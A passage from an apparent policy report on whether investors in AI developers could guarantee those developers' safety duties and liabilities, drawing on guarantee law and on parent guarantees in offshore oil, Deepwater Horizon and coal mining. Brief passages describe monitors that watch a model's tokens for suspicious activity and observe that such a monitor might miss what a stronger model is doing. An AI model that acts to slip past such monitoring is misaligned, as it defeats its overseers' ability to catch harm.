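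The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies mainly on disclosure. The European Commission has broader powers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

SB 53 counts a developer's revenue "together with its affiliates" when determining whether the developer is large. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. SpaceX's revenue therefore counts towards xAI's total, and a small laboratory bought by Alphabet would immediately face a large developer's duties. But the duties and penalties apply only to the developer, and SB 53 does not require affiliates to pay if the developer cannot. Amazon probably does not count as an affiliate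 of Anthropic, because it holds only non-voting shares and does not control the company.

The responsible company may also be a subsidiary of the one the backer invested in. OpenAI has assigned its SB 53 duties to OpenAI OpCo LLC and its European duties to OpenAI Ireland Limited. Microsoft holds shares in OpenAI Group PBC, which sits above both. A guarantee that named only the American subsidiary would not cover a European fine on the Irish one.

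A backer could easily guarantee the American fines, but there would be little point. Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. SB 53 addresses incidents that could cause more than $1 billion of damage, so one maximum fine is at most a thousandth of the loss, and any large developer could pay it. European fines could be much bigger, up to €1.2 billion for a provider with €40 billion of turnover, but a company with that turnover could usually pay.

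Guaranteeing the duties themselves is more complicated. A backer could pay for safety tests and lend staff to finish them, but it could not truthfully certify what happened inside the developer without seeing its records. None of the three laws requires a developer to provide a guarantee or other financial assurance, so a regulator would need new powers or the developer's agreement to get one.

### Damages for people harmed

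A debt to injured people suits a payment guarantee best, because a court or a settlement fixes the amount and names the people who should receive it. The amount can be unknown at the start, as when banks take guarantees of everything a borrower may come to owe, which they often do. In the first section's example, a backer that had guaranteed the $400 billion judgment would owe the $300 billion left after the developer paid its $100 billion, unless the guarantee had a cap.

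However, the guarantee would not help claimants prove that the developer was liable. The backer could normally use the developer's defences. In the example, the developer might argue that the criminals who disabled the payment systems caused the loss, and that it had taken reasonable care to stop them. If a court agreed, neither company would owe anything. This is a serious limit because courts have decided few cases about harm that strangers do with a general-purpose model. A new product liability directive, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, will make some claims easier because it treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not most purely financial losses.

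Claimants would need the guarantee most if the developer went bankrupt, and the law generally lets it survive. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but usually not against its guarantor, and a court order wiping out the company's debts does not wipe out the guarantor's. But a large injury case can take years, and if the developer failed before trial, claimants would have no judgment to present to the backer. A careful drafter would let claimants prove their losses directly against the backer, or have the backer accept the figure set by the bankruptcy court.

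### The cost of defined tasks

Some safety work is specific enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI has set up a system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An inspector could give the order and time the response. Other candidates for a guarantee are guarding model weights, keeping monitoring systems running, preserving records after an incident, and deleting copies of a model that nobody can safely maintain.

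Much of this work would matter most if the developer ran out of money. Suppose a bankrupt developer has to keep serving a model for 90 days while hospitals and banks switch to another supplier, and computing costs $10 million a day. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to its computing costs. At that rate, monitoring the model would cost $2 million a day, or $180 million over the 90 days. A year of guards and security engineers to protect the weights might cost another $20 million, bringing the total to $200 million. A backer could price a promise to pay that amount far more confidently than a promise to pay for every accident the model might cause.

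Cloud suppliers such as Amazon and Google could also do some of the work, because they run the computers Anthropic's models run on. But no general law requires an AI developer to fund its orderly closure, so a contract, licence or statute would first have to create the duty. Whichever is used would also have to deal with the bankruptcy trustee, who must raise money for creditors and may regard the weights as the most valuable remaining asset. A private right to enter the business and delete the weights could fail in a bankruptcy court, which protects the company's property from outsiders. A statutory duty would probably be more secure.

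### What happens when the promise changes

Two rules of guarantee law cause particular difficulty for documents that developers revise several times a year.

Under the first rule, a guarantor normally owes no more than the obligor owes. If a developer promises to run ten tests and then lawfully cuts the list to six, its guarantor is responsible for only six. A developer could therefore shrink its backer's guarantee by editing its own policy, without any action by the backer. A guarantee of duties under SB 53 would also shrink if California repealed the law or Congress overrode it.

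Under the second rule, a material change to the obligation can release the guarantor entirely if the guarantor did not consent to it. The leading English case is *Holme v Brunskill* (1878). A landlord let a farm with a flock of 700 sheep, and a guarantor promised that the tenant would return the flock in good condition. The landlord and tenant later agreed, without asking the guarantor, that the tenant would give up one field for a slightly lower rent. When the tenant returned a depleted flock, the Court of Appeal held that the guarantor owed nothing, even though the jury had thought the change immaterial. Unless a change is obviously trivial or can only help the guarantor, English courts let the guarantor decide whether to accept it.

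California's civil code releases a guarantor if the creditor alters the obligation "in any respect" without the guarantor's consent, though guarantors can waive this protection and commonly do. Many courts in other states reduce the guarantor's debt only by the loss the change caused.

The release rule mainly concerns changes the creditor agreed to, so a backer would probably still be bound if the developer rewrote its framework alone. The backer might be released if a regulator approved the rewrite, even if the new text was safer. For example, if a developer and a regulator agreed to add an expensive safeguard, the backer could argue that it had never agreed to guarantee that expense. A regulator holding a guarantee might therefore hesitate to accept improvements.

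Contract terms can deal with most of this:

- **A frozen text.** The parties attach a dated copy of the promises to the guarantee. The developer can add to its public framework whenever it likes, but if it removes something, the attached copy still binds both companies. The developer must sign the copy as a promise of its own, because otherwise there may be no debt for the backer to guarantee.
- **A named beneficiary.** A regulator or professional trustee receives the right to sue the backer directly and the duty to pass the money on. The backer and developer cannot amend or end the guarantee without its written consent. Otherwise they could weaken it between themselves, much as Johnson & Johnson and a subsidiary facing cancer claims replaced one funding agreement with a less generous one.
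- **Consent to changes.** The backer agrees beforehand that specified changes will not release it, such as corrections, updated tests and new safeguards below an agreed cost. Anything larger needs its signature, and if it refuses, the old text stays in force.

Courts read advance consent to changes narrowly. In *Triodos Bank v Dobbs* (2005), a company director had guaranteed a loan and accepted that the bank and the company might amend it. They later replaced the loan agreement with a new one, and the English Court of Appeal held that the guarantee did not cover the replacement. A backer that had consented to "updates" of Anthropic's policy could have argued in February 2026 that its guarantee did not cover the third version, which Anthropic described as a comprehensive rewrite.

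Many guarantees also contain a clause that makes the guarantor liable as if it were the main debtor, which protects the beneficiary if a court finds the developer's own promise invalid. A backer would want a higher price for such a clause because the backer would give up defences that an ordinary guarantor keeps.

### Working one clause through

Most frameworks promise some version of "no deployment above threshold X without safeguard Y". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" hacking ability. A model can reach that level by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Experts could disagree in good faith about which targets are reasonably hardened, and a court could not easily choose between them.

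An enforceable version would replace the phrase with a test. For example, an independent evaluator could keep ten simulated company networks, each with specified defences. A model would be above threshold X if it broke into at least three without human help. Safeguard Y could be a monitor like the one Constantin described at OpenAI, which samples every token (a small unit of text) that the model reads or writes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The monitor would pass if it caught at least 19 of 20 attacks staged by the evaluator using the model within that time.

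**Trigger.** The developer breaks the promise if it deploys a model above the threshold while the monitor is missing or has failed its test. A model without a current certificate counts as above the threshold, because the developer could otherwise avoid the clause by never testing. The parties could borrow SB 53's definition of deployment, which covers making a model available to outsiders but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, the developer would break its promise by sending the model to the evaluator.

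To prove a breach, the beneficiary needs the evaluator's certificate and a record of when outsiders first had access. The developer's own publications would not be enough. Anthropic issues Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, every three to six months, so a breach could be long over before one appeared. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, would also be a poor trigger for payment because it calls for judgment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats rigorous safety cases as something the company is still working towards. If the backer disputes the evaluator's finding, an independent expert could decide within 14 days.

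**Payment.** A developer may break its promise without harming anyone, so ordinary damages could be nil. The clause therefore needs a fixed sum, such as $5 million for each day of the breach. If the developer released the model on 1 March and the monitor passed on 21 March, it would owe $100 million for 20 days. If it did not pay within 30 days, the beneficiary could claim from the backer. English courts refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, and American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. The parties should therefore record how they reached the figure. A legislature could avoid the problem by setting the sum itself.

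A developer with tens of billions of dollars in cash could pay $100 million itself, so it would rarely need the backer's money for this clause. A backer that also hosts the model could more usefully promise to stop serving it if the breach continued for 24 hours after notice. This performance guarantee would work even if the developer refused to act. The hosting contract would have to permit the shutdown, or the backer would break that contract by keeping its promise.

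Fixed tests also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic abandoned tests specified in advance, partly because they could miss emerging risks, and it now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". If new models all broke into the ten networks, they would all need the monitor, which would be the cautious result. But a monitor good enough for today's models might miss what a stronger one was doing, and the developer could then satisfy the clause while running a dangerous system. The parties could review both tests every year and keep the old ones in force until they had signed replacements. Either the backer would have to accept that its obligation might become more expensive, or the beneficiary would have to accept that the guarantee might become inadequate for newer models.

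## How do parent guarantees work in offshore oil and gas?

Companies that drill for oil and gas at sea must eventually plug the wells, remove the platforms and clear the seabed, which the industry calls decommissioning. Companies have installed more than 55,000 wells and 7,000 platforms in American federal waters since the 1940s, according to *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a February 2024 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *The Mounting Offshore Oil & Gas Decommissioning Cost* (Burr, 2024) estimates the worldwide cost of decommissioning at more than $300 billion.

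The cleanup bill comes due after the field has stopped earning, and it often falls on a company that owns little else. A large producer typically develops a field, extracts the best of the oil, and sells what is left to a smaller company that can run old equipment more cheaply. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the federal agency that leases the seabed, noted in *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) that the buyers tend to be less experienced and that some are private equity firms. If such a buyer goes bankrupt before it plugs the wells, it is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Unlike the cost of an AI accident, the cleanup bill can be foreseen decades ahead.

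Even a solvent owner gains by delaying decommissioning. If money invested elsewhere earns 8 per cent a year, a $100 million job put off for ten years costs about $46 million in today's money. Sabin Center's *Decommissioning Offshore Oil & Gas Infrastructure* (2025) reports that participants in a 2025 workshop described an "industry playbook" for reducing the present value of these costs. Citing GAO figures, the Oil & Gas Journal (2024) reported that decommissioning was overdue for more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, over 75 per cent of the equipment that was idle or on expired leases. Regulators therefore try to get security while the field is still producing.

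### From the lease to the call on the guarantee

Until July 2026, two bureaus of the US Interior Department regulated this area. BOEM issued leases and demanded security, while the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) estimated clean-up costs and enforced the clean-up. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that Interior had merged them. *Critical minerals management on the federal seabed* (Smith, 2026) describes the remit of the merged agency, the Marine Minerals Administration. This section uses the old names because the regulations were written for BOEM and BSEE.

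A company that takes an offshore oil and gas lease must decommission whatever it builds there and whatever earlier owners left behind. Co-owners are jointly and severally liable, so a company with a 10 per cent share of a $60 million job may have to do the whole job and then pursue its partners for their shares. A company that sells its interest stays liable for the wells and platforms that were there when it sold, but not for anything the buyer adds.

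BOEM set the current rules on security in April 2024 (BOEM 2024). A company must provide $200,000 of security before it explores a lease and $500,000 before it produces from one. Those sums would cover little of the cost of removing a platform, so most of the protection has to come from the supplemental security that BOEM can demand from companies that might be unable to pay.

BSEE estimates how much money decommissioning will require. Since 2016, companies have had to report what they spend on it, and by 2024 BSEE had about 2,050 cost figures for wells, 1,235 for platforms and other facilities, and 1,020 for pipelines. The cost of removing similar equipment varies widely, so BSEE publishes P50, P70 and P90 estimates, which have a 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of covering the job. BOEM uses the P70 estimate. For floating platforms and other equipment with too few past cases, BSEE gives a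 single figure.

BOEM then decides whether the company has to provide anything. It exempts a company if the company or a co-owner has an investment-grade credit rating, which means BBB- or better on S&P's scale. BOEM can derive an equivalent rating for an unrated company from its audited accounts. A company is also exempt if the proved oil and gas under the lease is worth more than three times the cost of decommissioning, since another firm would probably want to buy the lease and take on the duty to decommission. BOEM chose BBB- as the threshold after studying defaults between 1981 and 2020. On average, 0.24 per cent of companies rated BBB- defaulted within a year, compared with 1.21 per cent of those rated BB- and 8.73 per cent of those rated B-.

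BOEM demands security from a company that fails these tests, and the company must normally provide it within 60 days. It can buy a surety bond, pledge US Treasury securities, pay into a decommissioning account, or offer a guarantee from a third party such as its parent. If it provides nothing, BOEM can penalise it, ask BSEE to suspend production, or start to cancel the lease. BOEM can also refuse to approve a sale of the lease until the buyer has provided its security. That power matters because when a weak owner replaces a strong one, it is usually through a sale.

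The guarantor must pass the credit-rating test itself. It cannot rely on oil reserves to qualify, because BOEM wants a guarantor with money readily available. The guarantor agrees that if the company defaults, it will either do the work or provide the money within seven days, and BOEM does not have to spend anything first. It also agrees not to challenge BOEM's finding that the company is in default. These terms apply even if the guarantee document omits them. A guarantor that wants to withdraw must give 90 days' notice and get BOEM's approval, and it remains liable for obligations that accrued before it withdrew. If the guarantor's credit rating falls below the threshold, the company has 72 hours to tell BOEM and replace the guarantee with other security.

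Suppose a small company with a B- rating owns a lease by itself, and BSEE's P70 estimate is $60 million. The remaining oil is worth $90 million, half of the $180 million that would exempt the company. BOEM demands $60 million. The company's A-rated parent guarantees $40 million, and the company buys a bond for the other $20 million.

Five years later the company stops work. BOEM writes to the parent and the surety with its reasons and the amount it wants, and gives them five business days to commit to finishing the job themselves. If the parent takes on the job, it has to complete it even if the cost exceeds $40 million, but if it pays instead, its liability is capped at $40 million. If the work then costs $75 million, BOEM can pursue the company and any past owners, but not the parent, for the missing $15 million.

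### The 2024 rule and the proposal to loosen it

Before 2024, BOEM weighed five criteria, including a company's net worth, time in business and compliance record, to decide whether it had to post additional security. BOEM granted many waivers. GAO found in 2015 that security covered less than 8 per cent of an estimated $38.2 billion in decommissioning liabilities. ATP Oil & Gas had a waiver when it filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Energy XXI and Stone Energy received theirs less than a year before they filed. More than 30 companies with offshore leases have gone bankrupt since 2009.

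The 2024 rule replaced the five criteria with tests based on credit rating and reserves. It also stopped BOEM from excusing a financially weak owner from posting security because a strong company had previously owned the lease. BOEM expected the rule to produce $6.9 billion in new security over three years.

The rule made guarantees easier to give. Previously a guarantor had to cover the obligations of every company on the lease, so the parent of a 10 per cent owner would also have guaranteed the owners of the other 90 per cent. Now, if BOEM agrees, a guarantor can limit its guarantee to a fixed sum or to particular tasks, and the company must find other security for the rest. BOEM reasoned that guarantors should not have to cover operations over which they "may have limited influence". Amazon could raise the same objection to an unlimited guarantee of Anthropic.

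Some commenters on the draft wanted BOEM to keep a company's safety record as a criterion and to refuse waivers to companies that had left old equipment standing. BOEM declined, replying that the "purpose of financial assurance is not to prevent problems" but to make sure there is money to fix them. BOEM can take that view because BSEE separately inspects the platforms and can shut them down.

In March 2026 the Interior Department proposed to reverse much of the 2024 rule, following President Trump's executive order on expanding American energy production.

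| | 2024 rule | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Credit rating that exempts a company | BBB- | BB- |
| Credit rating a guarantor needs | BBB- | BB- |
| A financially strong past owner | Does not excuse the present owner | Excuses the present owner from security for obligations the past owner shares |
| Cost estimate used | P70 | P50 |
| Suspending a demand during an appeal | Company must post a bond for the full amount | No bond |
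| Guarantees limited to a fixed amount | Allowed | Allowed |
| BOEM's estimate of the effect | $6.9 billion of new security | About $6.2 billion less financial burden |

Public comment on the proposal closed on 15 May 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, and Interior had issued no final rule by early December. The 2024 rule is therefore still the law, but it has had little effect. Industry associations and several states sued to stop it in June 2024, and the court paused the case in April 2025 at both sides' request. In March 2026, BOEM acknowledged that it had not yet required companies to provide the new security.

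The main disagreement is over whether current owners should have to provide security when a financially sound past owner is still liable. Independent producers argue that the 2024 rule changes the terms of past sales. When the major oil companies sold their ageing fields, they could have accepted a lower price and required the buyer to provide security. IPAA's *Coalition Offshore Financial Assurance Comment Letter* (2026), from a group led by the Independent Petroleum Association of America, contends that many of them chose the higher price, and that the government would now be obtaining security for them at the buyers' expense. BOEM now takes a similar view. In 2026 it wrote that security demanded where a sound past owner exists "serves to protect the predecessors", because the taxpayer can already turn to them.

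BOEM replied in 2024 that relying on past owners gives the present owner an excuse not to save for a cost it knows is coming, and that the government usually cannot call on bonds that a seller has arranged for itself. Both points are reasonable. As long as a past owner is financially sound, extra security mostly determines whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss. But past owners are in the same business as present ones. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment has warned that a rapid phase-out of offshore oil could cause a series of defaults, in which case several owners of the same field might fail together. Some fields also have no past owner, and BOEM says these have been causing larger losses in recent bankruptcies. The lower credit threshold also adds some risk. On BOEM's updated figures, 0.87 per cent of companies rated BB- default within a year, about four times the 0.21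 per cent for BBB-.

### Fieldwood Energy

In 2013 Fieldwood Energy, a private equity-backed company, bought the shallow-water Gulf fields of Apache, a much larger producer. Apache remained liable to the government for the wells and platforms it had sold. To protect itself in case Fieldwood failed to fund the clean-up, Apache obtained surety bonds and letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay on demand (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2024).

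Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2018 and again in August 2020. The second time, it had nearly $2 billion of borrowings and billions more in decommissioning obligations, according to its law firm, Weil. In a court filing reported by Reorg, a news service on distressed companies, Fieldwood's chief financial officer called an agreement with Apache over the old Apache fields the "cornerstone" of the restructuring.

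The plan divided Fieldwood's fields roughly by quality. Fieldwood's lenders took the better ones in exchange for about $1 billion of the debt it owed them. The old Apache fields went to a separate company, which was to spend its production income on cleaning them up, backed by Apache's bonds and letters of credit. Fieldwood abandoned most of the rest, and the duty to decommission them fell on co-owners and past owners.

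Past owners objected. BP estimated that the plan could cost it $340 million, and Shell opposed releasing Apache from its obligations, OE Digital's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan* reported. The court confirmed the plan in June 2021. It took effect that August, after settlements with the government and some of the past owners, according to Davis Polk's *Fieldwood Energy emerges from chapter 11 bankruptcy*.

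Weil says the plan dealt with all of Fieldwood's decommissioning obligations at no cost to the taxpayer, which was possible because other companies had to pay. In September 2021, within weeks of the plan taking effect, the company that had received the old Apache fields told BSEE it could not fund some of the work. BSEE ordered Apache and other past and present owners to do it. Apache estimated this would cost it about $1.2 billion, of which it expected to recover about $740 million from its security.

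The sureties that had issued the bonds did badly too. A surety that pays a debt can normally take over the creditor's claim and try to recover from the debtor's assets, a right called subrogation. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary, *Swiss Re v. Fieldwood Energy*, the plan transferred Fieldwood's fields free of those rights. The sureties appealed and lost. An AI backer that paid under a guarantee could have similar trouble recovering its money if the developer's lenders took the valuable assets first.

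Apache was liable because it had once owned the fields, even though it had never guaranteed Fieldwood's obligations. It bore the loss eight years after it sold them. Companies that invest in AI developers have no comparable liability. If Google sold its Anthropic shares, it would have no duty to pay for harm done by models that Anthropic built while Google was a shareholder.

### Britain, Norway and Australia

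The British government can make a parent company responsible for decommissioning even if the parent has not signed anything. Under section 29 of the Petroleum Act 1998, the Secretary of State can serve a notice requiring companies connected with a platform or pipeline to submit a decommissioning programme. Once the Secretary of State approves the programme, each company that submitted it must ensure it is carried out. The notice can go to the operator, the licence holders, their partners, anyone who owns part of the installation, and companies associated with any of these. Companies are associated if one controls the other or a third controls both, and owning half of the shares is enough for control.

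The minister may not serve a notice on owners outside the licence group, or on associated companies, while satisfied that the operator and licence holders have made adequate arrangements for the work, including financial ones. A parent can therefore avoid a notice by ensuring its subsidiary can pay for the work. The minister can also add some past owners to a programme later if the current ones look unlikely to complete it. A law on this model would cover Alphabet for DeepMind and SpaceX for xAI, but probably not Microsoft, Amazon or Google for their minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

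Norway asks for parent guarantees when it awards a licence. Section 10-7 of its Petroleum Act allows the ministry to require security then or at any later time, and subsidiaries of larger groups commonly provide a standard guarantee from the parent. The security can cover liability arising from the company's petroleum activities as well as its known obligations. Norwegian law makes licence holders liable for pollution damage without proof of fault, so a parent may be guaranteeing payment for a possible oil spill as well as the predictable cost of removing installations. The parent accepts this because the group wants the licence.

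Australia tightened its law after an offshore oil company failed. In 2016 Woodside, the country's largest oil and gas producer, sold the Laminaria and Corallina oil fields in the Timor Sea to Northern Oil & Gas Australia, a very small company. The sale included the *Northern Endeavour*, the ship moored over the fields to process and store their oil. In July 2019 the safety regulator stopped production because the ship was in poor condition. Northern Oil & Gas had no other significant income, and by February 2020 it was in liquidation. The government took over the ship and the wells, and recovered the cost through a levy of 48 Australian cents a barrel on the whole offshore industry.

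Stopping production was the right response to an unsafe ship, but it also cut off the money for the clean-up. This is a problem for any regulator that relies on the power to halt a business. An order taking an AI developer's main model off the market could likewise cut off the money for its safety commitments, unless somebody had arranged financial security before the order.

Australia's parliament passed reforms in 2021 that came into force in March 2022. If the present owner cannot do the work, regulators can now order past owners to do it, provided they held the title on or after 1 January 2021. They can also order related companies, and people who could have benefited significantly from the project or who were in a position to influence whether its owner complied with the law. Regulators must also approve changes in control of an owner, and holding 20 per cent of the votes can count as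 control. Of the laws described here, Australia's comes closest to covering a strategic investor, because it considers benefit and influence as well as majority ownership.

### Deepwater Horizon

A blowout is a better comparison for an AI catastrophe than decommissioning, which is a routine expense. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from BP's Macondo well into the Gulf for 87 days. Federal law required companies to show in advance that they could pay for a spill, but never required proof of more than $150 million. The same law capped an operator's liability for damages at $75 million on top of clean-up costs, with exceptions for gross negligence and breaches of safety regulations. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and the accident eventually cost it more than $60 billion.

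BP held the lease for the well in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill through a subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production, but the whole group paid for the damage. In June 2010, after a meeting at the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims and pledged some of its income from Gulf oil as security. It suspended its dividend and sold assets to raise the money. Its share price had fallen by more than half in ten weeks. A damaged AI developer would face the same wrong-way risk, in which a company's ability to pay falls just as its liabilities rise. BP survived because it had oil fields and refineries around the world.

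Formal guarantees came later, in a settlement that a federal court approved in April 2016. BP Exploration & Production agreed to pay the federal government, five states and local authorities up to $20.8 billion over more than 15 years. The governments were taking a long credit risk on a subsidiary, so they obtained guarantees from its American parent, BP Corporation North America, and from BP p.l.c. in London. They could also demand early payment if BP p.l.c. became insolvent or was taken over.

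These guarantees were narrower than an AI guarantee would have to be. They covered a known sum after the liability had become clear, and they came from a group that was still rich and wanted to keep working in the United States. Refusing might also have cut the group off from federal business. In November 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts, including new offshore leases, and it lifted the ban only in March 2014. A government could hardly count on the backer of a bankrupt AI developer to agree to a similar guarantee, because the backer could lose its investment and carry on with the rest of its business.

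BP owned 65 per cent of the lease. Anadarko, an American oil producer, held 25 per cent, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui Oil Exploration, held 10 per cent. Anadarko and MOEX did not run the well, and both disputed BP's demands that they share the costs. In 2011 MOEX settled with BP for $1.065 billion and Anadarko for $4 billion. In return, BP dropped its claims against them and agreed to cover most of the damages that others might win from them. Anadarko wanted protection in case the BP subsidiary that made this promise could not keep it. BP Corporation North America therefore guaranteed the promise, and BP p.l.c. agreed to take over as guarantor if BP Corporation North America's net worth fell below an agreed level.

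In separate government cases, MOEX agreed to a settlement worth $90 million, and a court ordered Anadarko to pay a $159.5 million penalty in 2015, although the judge did not find it to blame for the spill. In all, the two companies paid about $5.3 billion, which was less than a tenth of the loss, although they had owned 35 per cent of the lease.

Passive minority partners can therefore end up paying billions for an accident they did not cause. But Anadarko and MOEX held the lease in their own names and had signed an agreement with BP to share the costs of the well. BP's shareholders lost their dividends and much of their share value, but they were not liable for the costs of the accident. Amazon and Google are in a similar position to those shareholders at Anthropic. They would share liability as Anadarko did only if a government licensed AI models and made the main investors joint holders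 of the licence, or if the investors agreed by contract to share the losses.

### Which of these conditions AI development meets

Parent guarantees work tolerably well for offshore decommissioning because its cost can be estimated. BSEE bases its estimates on thousands of past bills, but it publishes a range because they can still be wrong by a wide margin. AI developers have no similar record for the damages their models might cause. They could estimate the cost of defined tasks, such as guarding model weights, much more reliably. Offshore regulators have not solved the problem of accident damages either. They required companies to show they could cover up to $150 million before an accident that cost more than $60 billion.

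An offshore default is also easy to recognise, because the regulator can check whether the well was plugged by the deadline. The guarantor has promised in advance to accept the regulator's finding. Most AI safety promises have no such test, and the developer usually judges its own compliance.

Offshore regulators have leverage over companies. BOEM can withhold a lease, block its sale or stop production, and Norway can refuse a licence to a subsidiary whose parent will not sign a guarantee. No American law requires an AI developer to hold a licence before training or releasing a model. The European Commission has some leverage because it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but only once the model is on the market. A developer could also serve its model from a data centre in another country, whereas an oil company cannot move its field. Leverage also helps only if the regulator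 is prepared to use it, as the unenforced 2024 rule shows.

The state is a natural beneficiary of parent guarantees in offshore oil and gas because it owns the seabed, would have to clean up an abandoned field itself, and can call on a guarantee decades after signing it. After an AI accident, most of the losses would fall on private victims, but nobody currently has the job of holding security for them.

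The last condition is a guarantor that can pay and has a reason to sign. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could pay, since each is worth far more than BP was in 2010, but AI backers have less reason to sign than oil companies do. An oil company guarantees its subsidiary because the subsidiary cannot otherwise get or keep the lease, and the parent collects the profit from the oil. Alphabet and SpaceX also collect the profit from DeepMind and xAI, but no regulator is asking them for a guarantee. Minority investors such as Microsoft and Amazon have less to gain and less control.

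## How have parent guarantees performed in other industries?

Regulators and claimants have relied on promises from parent companies in coal mining, banking, nuclear power and injury claims. The parents that paid had usually signed for a definite sum and had other businesses to draw on. The weaker promises were vaguely worded, let the parties change the terms without asking the people the promises were meant to protect, or came from parents that shared the debts of the company they backed.

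### Coal

American law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide security for the cost. States may accept a self-bond, in which a financially sound company promises to pay without putting up collateral. In 1983 the OSMRE, the federal office that oversees coal mining, let states accept a parent company's guarantee of its subsidiary's self-bond. It later allowed guarantees from unrelated companies too.

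The miner or its guarantor must pass a financial test, and a credit rating of A or better is enough. Without one, a company can qualify with $10 million of tangible net worth (its assets minus its debts, excluding items such as goodwill), total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and current assets of at least 1.2 times its current liabilities. Current federal regulations limit a company's self-bonds and guarantees together to 25 per cent of its tangible net worth. If the miner or guarantor stops passing the test, the miner has 90 days to find other security. If it can't, it must stop mining and start restoring the land.

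Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, then the three largest American coal companies, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. They had $2.3 billion of self-bonds, according to *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a network of community groups that wants to abolish the practice. Wyoming held the largest share of these bonds and had to decide what to accept while the companies reorganised.

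| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | What Wyoming could claim if the company failed to clean up | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | $486 million | Up to $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | $727 million | $127 million | 17% |

Wyoming accepted these sums because it feared that asking for more would cause a default. Arch told the bankruptcy court that full security would take more than 80 per cent of its available cash, Barba (2016) reported. In 2015 Wyoming had ordered Alpha to replace its self-bond, and Alpha cited pressure from Wyoming and West Virginia when it went bankrupt a few months later. Wyoming then let Alpha go on mining without valid security because it thought a working mine was more likely to pay for its own clean-up. Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

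The financial test should have excluded these companies much earlier. Cohn explains that Arch and Peabody passed it by offering guarantees from mid-level subsidiaries, such as Arch Western Resources and Peabody Investments Corporation. These subsidiaries had good accounts, and the rules did not require regulators to examine the heavily indebted parent at the top. But the subsidiaries had also backed their parents' borrowing, so they filed for bankruptcy when their parents did. The accounts were unreliable too. After its bankruptcy, Peabody cut the stated value of its land and coal from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion.

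An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by accepting a guarantee from OpenAI Group PBC for its subsidiary OpenAI OpCo. Both companies depend on the same models and customers, so an accident large enough to bankrupt one would probably bankrupt the other.

All three coal companies survived, so Wyoming never had to test its claims. Peabody arranged $1.26 billion of surety bonds before leaving bankruptcy, according to World Coal's *Peabody Energy announces plans for US reclamation assurances*, and Earthjustice's *Environmental Groups Applaud Decision to Replace Self-Bonding with Stronger Protections* reported that Arch's plan required it to replace all its Wyoming self-bonds. Surety companies were willing to sell this cover. Cloud Peak Energy, a competitor that had not gone bankrupt, replaced its self-bonds with surety bonds in 2016 by putting up collateral worth 15 per cent of the new bonds,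 and a year later the sureties accepted 5.5 per cent. The companies could probably have afforded surety bonds if regulators had insisted on them while the industry was prosperous.

West Virginia had a harder time. Alpha's lenders planned to take its most profitable mines, mainly in Wyoming, and leave the old Appalachian ones behind. The state objected to the sale and got a settlement that included $100 million in additional bonds, $39 million in cash or letters of credit, and about $209 million in further funding over several years, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *DEP Reaches Agreement in Principle with Alpha Natural Resources*. Months after the court approved the plan, Alpha disclosed $100 million of expenses that it had not accounted for. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported that the state sued and got a claim on Alpha's headquarters, appraised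 at $6.3 million, plus a $4 million letter of credit and a $4.5 million guarantee from Contura, the company that had bought the better mines.

Coal companies did much worse at keeping their promises to sick miners. The law makes operators pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease, and the Labor Department let some large companies insure themselves. GAO found that when Alpha, Patriot Coal and James River Coal went bankrupt, the department held $27.4 million of collateral from them, and an estimated $865 million of benefits passed to a federal trust fund. The collateral equalled about 3 per cent of those benefits. The miners kept their benefits because the government had already created the fund, but no such fund exists for people harmed by an AI accident.

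GAO recommended in 2018 that Congress end self-bonding for coal. The Interior Department neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had already withdrawn its advice that states refuse new self-bonds. Officials must also monitor a company's finances when a guarantee depends on them. Staff at OSMRE, the office responsible, fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation*, published in October 2026.

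### Banking

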